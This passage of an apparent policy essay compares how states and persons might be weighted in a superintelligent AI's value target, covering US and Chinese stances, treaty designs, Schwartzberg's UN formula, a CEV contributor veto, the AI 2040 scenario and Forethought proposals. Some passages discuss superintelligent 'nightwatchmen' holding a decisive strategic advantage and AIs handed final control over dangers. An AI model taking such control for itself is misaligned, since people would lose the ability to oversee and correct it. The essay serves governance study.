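China's interests changed as well. In 1997 its carbon dioxide emissions per person were below the world average. By 2023 they were around 8 tonnes a year, against a world average of under 5, so equal shares per person would have required deep cuts in China too. Countries in the climate talks have never agreed on a voting rule and proceed by consensus, which makes it hard to impose a formula on any country that would lose by it.

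Even contraction and convergence would have given emissions allowances to governments. It would have set each nation's share by population and let its government use that share as it liked. In the terms used here, it was the population rule with governments as spokesmen.

### Where equality turned up

The same country can have very different weights depending on what the members are deciding.

| Body or proposal | United States | China | India | Tuvalu |
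|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | 0.52% | 0.52% | 0.52% | 0.52% |
| UN Security Council | veto | veto | no permanent seat | no permanent seat |
| IMF | 16.5% | 6.1% | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Equal emission rights (never adopted) | 4.2% | 17.0% | 17.8% | 0.0001% |

In the UN and in the IMF's basic votes, powerful states accepted equal units where little was at stake. They also accepted them in the US Senate, which can reject any law, and in the EU's unanimity rule, which covers tax and foreign policy. In those two cases, the existing rules already required the small states' consent, and the large states wanted a union badly enough to accept equal units in exchange. When the UN was founded at San Francisco, small states had less leverage because they needed the organization more than the great powers did.

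In a bargain over AI, a country's power to refuse will probably matter more than the fairness of its claim. The Netherlands could withhold ASML's chipmaking machines, but Tuvalu has little to withhold. The US Senate is therefore a poor precedent for giving Tuvalu an equal national share, 0.52%, of an AI's value target unless the leading powers come to need its agreement.

Population has counted in binding decisions in only two of the five bodies, the US House and the Council of the EU. Democracies built the Council, and the states that created the House at least had elected legislatures, though women, enslaved people and many poorer men could not vote. Two cases cannot show whether population counts only among democracies, because the members of both unions also share courts, a market and a good deal of trust, which may have mattered instead. The EU requires new members to be democracies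 but does not reduce the weight of a member's population if it stops being one. V-Dem classed Hungary as an autocracy for years, and its people still counted in full.

Dictatorships can also apportion seats by population when the legislature has no real power. Stalin's constitution of 1936 gave one chamber of the Soviet parliament a deputy for every 300,000 people and the other 25 deputies for each republic. This looks much like the Connecticut Compromise, but the Communist Party made the parliament's decisions.

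None of the five bargains gave equal weight per person to powers that were hostile to one another. In nuclear arms negotiations, the United States and Russia preferred equal ceilings, an arrangement that gives equal weight to each state. The New START treaty of 2010 allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads, although the United States has more than twice as many people. Rivals have also signed declarations that all human beings have equal rights, but those declarations did not set anyone's weight in a joint decision.

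### What Washington and Beijing say about representation

The American government opposes a common body to represent countries in governing AI. "We totally reject global governance of AI," Trump's science adviser told a summit in New Delhi (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He said that governance must be local because it has to serve "particular people", and warned other countries against sacrificing "national self-determination" to international schemes. At the UN in September 2025, the United States alone pushed back while other countries mostly called for cooperation, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

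Trump repeated the point in Shenzhen in November 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, his administration's term for AI in general. The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that Berkowitz reported, which has two parties and no votes to weight, may therefore cover much more ordinary technology than its name suggests.

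American officials do accept cooperation among chosen partners. The AI Action Plan of July 2025, as quoted in Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026), supports "likeminded nations working together" but opposes rules that reflect other countries' values or Chinese companies' influence. The State Department leads one such group, Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals. It has 24 signatories, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Taiwan endorsed the group's principles in a separate statement, an arrangement that is easier for a supply-chain group to make than for the UN.

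China's government, by contrast, wants every state to take part in governing AI. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, which Backer (2025) reprints in *AI Within the Cognitive Cage of the "Official" (士)*, proposes to make the UN "the main channel" and to build a fair multilateral system that respects national sovereignty. In the 2026 white paper, China's State Council Information Office goes further. It calls sovereign equality the first principle of the UN Charter and says that all countries, large or small, are "equally entitled to participate in, deliberate on, and benefit from" global governance. It also says that AI governance should proceed in a spirit of "equal rights".

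Those rights belong to countries. The white paper says that people everywhere take part in global governance and benefit from it, but its proposals on representation concern states, and it uses "democracy in international relations" to mean that a few states should not dominate the others. This wording matches the state rule, even though the government that issued the paper would have far more weight if population counted.

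There are reasons not to take the language as an offer. The white paper supports more seats for developing countries on the Security Council but does not propose giving up China's veto. Backer reads the action plan as a system in which leading states guide the rest, much as a Leninist party guides a consultative assembly. Jamestown Foundation's *White Paper Promotes New World Order* argues that the strategy is to displace the United States with the help of poorer countries. That strategy would explain support for equal votes, which give a country with many friends among small states more influence without requiring it to have much weight of its own.

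China has also started its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries founded in Shanghai in July 2026. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that it operates outside the UN system. That fits awkwardly with calling the UN the main channel. In its announcement, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs promises "extensive consultation" but does not mention how members will vote. Kazakhstan has joined both this organization and Pax Silica.

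The UN's forum on AI gives each member state an equal seat, as the General Assembly does. All 193 members could attend its first session in Geneva in July 2026, and the United States sent working-level officials. Tanner and colleagues report an estimate by the UN's scientific panel that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. That leaves about 10% for all the other members combined.

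### Decisions that cannot be taken back

All five bargains concerned bodies or treaties with limited powers, whose members could usually leave. Britain left the EU, the United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, and the Soviet Union signed at Bretton Woods but never joined the IMF. A country that loses a vote on fishing quotas in the Council may win the next one. A value target might cover everything and never change, and nobody could leave it. Some governments probably accepted small weights because they could leave, decline to join, or win later votes, so they may be less willing to accept small weights in an AI's value target.

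The political scientist James Fearon made a similar argument about treaties in 1998. The longer an agreement will last, the more each side gains from holding out for better terms, so a lasting deal can be harder to reach even when everyone wants one. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock had suggested that a long horizon instead makes agreement easier, because people who don't know whether they will be in the majority or the minority have reason to choose fair rules.

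The convention of 1787 offers some support for Buchanan and Tullock's premise that expectations matter, but not for their hopeful conclusion. Georgia was one of the least populous states but voted against equality in the Senate, and Bedford said this was because it expected to become large. If the list of people or states in a value target closes on a fixed date, every government can calculate its weight before it signs instead of guessing as Georgia did, so Fearon's problem seems the more serious one. Uncertainty about what the AI would find when it extrapolated people's values might make governments more cautious, but not necessarily fairer.

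The better precedents for a permanent target are the rules for amending earlier agreements. Amending the UN Charter requires the consent of all five permanent members. Amending the IMF's Articles of Agreement requires 85% of the votes, and amending the EU treaties requires the consent of every member. A US state can lose its equal vote in the Senate only if it agrees. In each case at least one state has a veto, and the outcome is not decided by counting persons. A leading power would therefore probably ask for a veto over the whole target before it discussed anyone's weight, including its own.

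Even those rules have not always held. The Articles of Confederation declared the American union "perpetual" and required every state to agree to any change. The delegates at Philadelphia nevertheless wrote a constitution that needed only nine of the thirteen states to ratify it, and it took effect before North Carolina and Rhode Island had joined. People who came to regret an AI's value target could not get around the rules in this way if the AI were built to stop them from changing it.

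## Schemes in which states sign and persons are counted

A leading power with a veto over the whole target could still accept one that counts persons, because the parties that consent to an agreement need not be the units it counts. Governments signed the European Convention on Human Rights, but individuals can use it to take their own governments to court. Governments also wrote the treaties behind the European Parliament, whose members the EU's voters elect directly. Those voters don't have equal weight, though. Malta's 6 seats and Germany's 96 give a Maltese voter about nine times as much representation as a German voter.

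Designers of a value target have at least four ways to seek consent from states while counting persons. For each, it matters whether a strong authoritarian state would sign and, if it did, whether its citizens' own values would count.

### A treaty to count persons

In the simplest design, governments ratify a target built on the person rule. The treaty would fix a closing date for the list of people, the method for working out their values, the common scale and the tests the AI must pass. A joint team would then build the AI, and inspectors from each country would check it before anyone switched it on. After that, no government would enter any values.

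The parties could also set up checks now to hold whoever finishes the AI to the agreement, as Arbital suggests for CEV. They would find it easier to agree before the AI produces an answer, so the treaty might have to forbid previews of that answer, even though cautious governments would want them.

Authoritarian governments have signed treaties that give rights to individuals. China signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which promises genuine elections, in 1998 but has never ratified it. Turkey, which V-Dem classes as an autocracy, belongs to the European Convention on Human Rights, but it kept the philanthropist Osman Kavala in prison for years after the European Court of Human Rights called for his release in 2019. Governments risk little by signing a treaty when they can ignore its obligations. They could not ignore an AI that already pursued the target, so these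 signatures are poor evidence that they would sign a treaty giving each person equal weight in that target.

The treaty could offer the rulers a share in return for signing. Moorhouse's model treats the 3,000 officials who run China as one party and assumes they care only about themselves. With even odds of winning, they would settle for 1% of everything. Equally selfish American leaders would want another 1%, which would leave 98% for the person rule. Britain did something similar in 1833, when Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire and paid slave owners £20 million, about 40% of the government's yearly spending, but gave the enslaved nothing.

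The share that officials would want rises steeply with their confidence of winning. Those who gave China an 80% chance of winning would want about 16%. Some rulers want obedience more than wealth. If they could use their share to create new people to rule, the treaty would have to protect those people too.

This treaty would count citizens' own values in full, so a strong authoritarian government would probably refuse to sign unless it expected to lose the race or was paid.

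### Averaging people, payments and states

Joseph Schwartzberg, an American geographer, proposed in 2004 to weight votes in a reformed UN by averaging three percentages:

weight = (P + C + M) ÷ 3

P is a country's share of the population of all UN members, C is its share of contributions to the UN budget, and M is its share of UN membership, which is 1/193 for every country. Averaging the three gives tiny states less influence than equal votes would, and populous poor states less than a count of persons would. A state can offset a low share on one measure with a high share on another, unlike under the EU's double majority, which applies two tests separately.

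The table uses populations for 2026 and the UN's assessed contributions for 2025 to 2027.

| Country | Population | Contributions | Membership | Blended weight | Weight of one person (person rule = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 17.0% | 20.0% | 0.52% | 12.5% | 0.74 |
| United States | 4.2% | 22.0% | 0.52% | 8.9% | 2.1 |
| India | 17.8% | 1.1% | 0.52% | 6.5% | 0.36 |
| Tuvalu | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.52% | 0.17% | 1,530 |

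In Schwartzberg's figures, the United States had the largest weight at 9.1%, followed by China with 7.7%, Japan with 7.3% and India with 6.0%. China has since moved ahead because its share of the budget rose from about 2% to 20%. Japan would now have only 3.0%. If designers had fixed a value target with Schwartzberg's weights in 2004, Japan would still have nearly as much weight as China.

Contributions are the weakest part of the formula. Schwartzberg wanted to count only money governments had actually paid, so if the United States withheld its whole contribution for a year, its weight would fall to 1.6% and China's would rise to 14.4%. If governments could also pay more than their assessment, they could buy weight. The UN's regular budget for 2026 is about $3.45 billion, so another 1% of the weight would cost a little over $100 million a year. That is often less than the price of two fighter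 jets, and governments would quickly bid it up.

Schwartzberg was designing votes for delegates, and his formula leaves open who supplies a nation's values. Suppose the designers enter the average of its citizens' scores, ūₛ(x). The AI then maximizes

W(x) = ⅓ Σₛ Pₛūₛ(x) + ⅓ Σₛ Cₛūₛ(x) + ⅓ Σₛ Mₛūₛ(x)

The first term is the person rule and the last is the state rule, so the AI in effect averages three value targets. Citizens' values count in every country, though unequally. If governments supply the scores instead, citizens' values need not count at all. In that case autocratic governments would have about half of the blended weight, because autocracies have 74% of the people and 51% of the states, and pay roughly 30% of the UN's budget, with China paying most of that share.

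A strong authoritarian state could well sign the version in which governments speak for their citizens. China would have more weight than any other country. The blend would also suit Washington better than the person rule, since Washington would accept it with a chance of winning as high as 0.74, compared with 0.66 under the person rule. If citizens' averages were used instead, China would have the same total weight, but its leaders would lose control of it, as they would under the person rule.

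### A yes-or-no check for the builders

Under Arbital's contributor check, the AI counts everyone equally, but the people who built it can block the result. Several details of the procedure matter more if the builders are states.

The AI first works out humanity's wishes as if the contributors had no check on the result. It removes any worry about the check from the people it models, because they might otherwise limit their wishes to please the contributors. The AI also removes any thought among the contributors that they might do better under the fallback or by starting again, so that they judge only whether the result is too horrible to allow.

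Yudkowsky would let the people who check CEV's result answer only yes or no, because they might otherwise edit it to fit their own values. He imagines ancient Greeks who build CEV and are horrified to find that the result has no glorious deaths in battle. If they could edit it, they would put the deaths back. But if they didn't look at all, a mistake in their code might turn the world into paperclips. He suggests, as one option, putting a single volunteer in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that nothing else the volunteer has learned gets out.

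Contributors are weighted by what they did for the project. Yudkowsky leaves open whether to measure what they achieved, what they could reasonably have expected to achieve, or what share of their possible contribution they made. Suppose the United States and China build the AI together and the designers measure contributions by computing power. The UN panel estimates that the United States has 75% of the capacity of the world's largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, so Americans would have five-sixths of the contributors' weight.

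The AI extrapolates the contributors too. Xi Jinping's part in the check would therefore go to what he would want if he knew more and understood himself better, and that person might approve of things that Xi now forbids. A government would surely prefer a real veto, which its actual leaders cast. But actual leaders can say no just to get better terms. Several vetoes also make failure likely. If each of five governments has an independent 10% chance of rejecting the result, the chance that at least one does so is

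1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

The fallback is a particular risk for rulers, because after a rejection the AI drops the parts of people's decision-making that would ignore everyone else. A ruler who thinks that way could lose his own share. Yudkowsky argues that if the contributors also reject the second result, fairness does not oblige them to run something they would regret having built.

The check can cancel a result based on citizens' values but cannot replace those values with the government's. A strong authoritarian state with a real veto would risk little by signing. But if it had a good fallback, it would also have little reason to approve the result.

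### How AI 2040 mixes its units

The most detailed recent plan for a deal over AI, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, counts different things at different stages. The group, an American nonprofit, presents the scenario as a recommendation for how governments should handle the arrival of superintelligence, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (9 July 2026) reports that the group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 and spread power across more companies and countries.

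The deal is between the American and Chinese governments. *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes the steps. The two governments take joint control of new AI chips, track down about 98.5% of existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. They then raise a shared ceiling on what AIs can do. Other countries join later as observers with almost no vote, in return for access to the AIs and a share of the wealth.

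A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, quotes the scenario's account of a dispute in 2031, when a Chinese company makes progress on AIs that keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The president calls Xi, they threaten and yell at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. In general, practices disappear when "a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)" considers them unsafe. This weighting determines which training methods are banned, not whose values the AIs pursue.

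Astral Codex Ten expects the choice of values to come later, when each country with AIs either gives them its own values or leaves the choice to companies and individuals. The AIs then settle conflicts by bargaining. Around 2040, people give trustworthy AIs final control over dangers such as nuclear weapons, while presidents and party leaders continue to run ordinary policy. Persons become the unit in the epilogue, where, according to commenters on the announcement, everyone gets a share of the resources of space that they can sell, and there are rules against slavery and torture.

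| What has to be settled | Unit in *AI 2040* |
|---|---|
| Which training methods to ban | Nations, by bargaining clout |
| What values the AIs have | Countries, companies or individuals |
| Who runs ordinary policy after 2040 | Existing governments |
| Who owns the resources of space | Persons |

The critical essay argues that the first of these arrangements is incomplete. Agreements normally narrow what the parties can fight over, as the World Trade Organization's dispute procedure is supposed to. In *AI 2040*, each government can wreck the other's computing power if it accepts losing its own, but they have no procedure for settling a quarrel before it reaches that point. The essay suggests that this procedure is missing because any version Washington liked would probably be unacceptable to Beijing, and neither would want a third country to have the deciding vote. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes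 Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* objects that a shared fear of AI does not settle who keeps the lead, who sets the limits or who gets the gains.

One of the scenario's authors replied under the essay that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt something better. Even a loose arrangement, with public research and each side able to retaliate, is better than no deal. That seems right for decisions about training methods, which the two governments can revisit. Washington and Moscow managed their arsenals for decades without a voting rule. But their treaties fixed the numbers of weapons, while this deal leaves the shares of the future to be negotiated later.

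Another commenter there gives a reason to doubt that persons would do well in that negotiation. The commenter argues that for any plan that spreads power, there is an otherwise identical plan that lets the people who carry it out keep the power, and they will prefer that one. The commenter's example was a privacy protection, but the argument applies more strongly to the epilogue, because two governments able to divide space among eight billion people could also divide it between themselves.

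A reader of the announcement pointed out that the scenario distinguishes the interests of the president, Congress and the heads of AI companies but treats China as one actor, even though a deal that enriched ordinary Chinese people could weaken the officials who have to sign it. Another reader answered that those officials might lose power or even their lives if America won the race. That gives them a good reason to want some deal, but a much weaker reason to give each citizen a share that officials do not control.

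### Rights inside a national share

A government might more readily accept a scheme that gives each person a share if the government received the shares first. In the fourth design, each nation gets part of the world's future resources, in proportion to population or by some other rule. In return, its government must divide that part among its citizens, let them leave, and never allow slavery or torture. The AI enforces these conditions and otherwise leaves each nation alone.

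If about 20 billion galaxies are within reach, dividing them equally among living people gives each person roughly 2.4 galaxies and China as a whole about 3.4 billion.

Much depends on whether people who leave can take their share with them. If they can't, someone who emigrates from China has to live on the charity of another nation. If they can, a nation's share is always

(people who stay) ÷ (everyone on the list)

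and a government that treats people badly loses resources as they go. It would also have a strong motive to stop them. About three million people left East Germany before its government closed the border in Berlin in 1961.

A right to leave is of little use to people who cannot imagine leaving. In a comment on the announcement, Wei Dai, who devised the Dr. Evil scenario, asked what would prevent people from telling their AIs to keep them faithful to a creed. Some believers would do it sincerely, and others would copy them to show that they were just as loyal. A ruling party could demand that everyone prove their loyalty in the same way.

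Some readers of *AI 2040* therefore fear that a deal like this would leave an autocracy in charge of its part of the universe forever. Dictatorships have often collapsed or, like China's after Mao, loosened once the dictator died. Medicine will probably have stopped ageing by the time of full superintelligence, according to Astral Codex Ten, and AIs that guard against coups would also protect whoever was in power. Most of the victims would be people born after the list closed, who would have no share of their own and could vastly outnumber China's current population.

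Another problem is that if people can sell their shares, a few buyers could end up with most of them. In 1992, Russia's government began giving citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and within a few years a small group of businessmen controlled much of the country's industry. If computing power keeps people alive in the far future, those who sell early might also have much shorter lives than those who buy.

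A commenter on the announcement doubts that this would happen on a large scale, because there may not be enough money on Earth to buy more than a small minority of the shares. *On Owning Galaxies* doubts that property rights would survive superintelligence. They would probably survive only if a powerful AI enforced them, which is what this design assumes. Even then, an authoritarian government could order its citizens to sell it their shares for a token sum, which would turn the shares for persons back into a national share. A ban on sales would be the obvious remedy.

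These rules are all hard to enforce far from Earth, because news of a violation in another galaxy may take millions of years to arrive. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops a suggestion from the space supplement to *AI 2040*. Every probe that leaves the solar system would carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman". The nightwatchman would keep a decisive strategic advantage wherever the probe settled, inspect how people there used their computers, and let no further probe leave without a copy of itself. It would step in only to prevent a few extreme harms, such as stealing other people's resources or creating suffering on an astronomical scale.

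Forethought admits that this would require extensive surveillance. A bad code of rules might become permanent, and a single fault shared by identical nightwatchmen could endanger every settlement. Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal without a guarantee that the nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code. Even a narrow code needs definitions, and according to a commenter on the announcement, the space supplement concedes that slavery and torture are hard to define and expresses hope that superintelligence will help.

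The length of the code largely determines who would sign. A strong authoritarian state might accept a code that banned only torture and slavery, although the state would have to live with an enforcer more powerful than its own army. One-party rule, censorship and a compulsory ideology would remain legal, and citizens' own values would count for little. Those values would count for much more if the code also required an equal division of the nation's share, banned sales and let people leave with their share. But the government would then control almost nothing more than it would under the person rule, and it would have the same reasons to refuse.

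### A project run by democracies

Another approach is to exclude authoritarian governments from the decision. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI might become a world government without anyone planning it. The project's board would decide what the AI should do, and if the AI soon became superintelligent, that decision could bind everyone. Votes on the board would then work like weights in a value target.

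A companion note, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), includes a draft treaty modeled on Intelsat, the organization through which governments built a worldwide satellite network. Nine democracies with about 9% of the world's people would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Each member's voting power would depend on its equity in the project.

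| Holder | Equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing, half in equal parts and half by population | 10% |
| For sale to other countries, and to companies without voting rights | 23% |

The United States could settle ordinary questions alone. Major ones, including the AI's alignment target, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. If the founders all voted together, their 67% would be just enough to decide the target without anyone else. The eight besides the United States would hold about 1.9% each on average, so a single dissent would normally leave the rest short of two-thirds. The other 33% could not block united founders, even if China bought every share on sale and everyone else outside the coalition voted with it.

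Forethought wants fixed votes because otherwise the country whose population grew fastest, perhaps by adding digital citizens, could take over. It rejects one vote per country because about a hundred small countries would have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Fewer than 70 UN members meet that threshold, but the objection holds. The draft treaty is unequal in a different way, since it would give Americans about 12 times the weight they would have if every person counted equally. Forethought justifies this mainly as a concession needed to get the United States to agree.

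It gives three reasons for leaving out authoritarian states. First, the United States would be unlikely to give up enough power for a worldwide democracy, and might build AGI alone if others insisted on one. Second, including these states would add only modestly to moral diversity. Expanding from hundreds of millions of voters to eight billion multiplies the number of people represented by only about ten, compared with a hundred million when going from one ruler to a hundred million voters. Third, a survey of 24 countries found that 64% of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or by the army, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join such a project.

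The second argument is weak for anybody in the excluded 91%, whose values do not become less important because they come last in the multiplication. The survey is a more serious worry that also applies to the person rule, because counting citizens directly would include their preference for strong rulers. But someone who wants a strong leader at home may not want one for the world, and under CEV the AI would check whether people would still favor strong rulers if they were better informed.

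Forethought counts countries outside the project as "in good standing" if they stop training frontier models and refrain from attacking members. These countries get cheap access to some of the AIs, trade in AI products, a promise that nobody will use AI to violate their sovereignty, and the reserved equity. If every UN member qualified, India would have about 0.92% of the total equity, China 0.88% and Tuvalu 0.026%. The draft doesn't make clear whether this equity carries votes. It ties votes to equity but lists influence over decisions only as a benefit of membership. Countries that break the conditions would lose all AI-related trade.

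China could also join by investing, and Forethought leaves Taiwan off the list of founders partly to make that easier. A Chinese government that expected to lose the race should welcome good standing, since it would keep its territory and get some of the wealth. At even odds in Moorhouse's model, it would want 1%, slightly more than the reserved equity would bring. Chinese citizens would get much less, because the money would go to their government, the promise of sovereignty would protect that government from outsiders, and nine other countries would choose the AI's values.

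Forethought intends the arrangement to be temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's members replaced their interim terms of 1964 with permanent ones in 1973. But the UN Charter put a review conference on the agenda after ten years, and the members have never held one. A coalition that alone controlled a superintelligence would be under even less pressure to reopen its terms.
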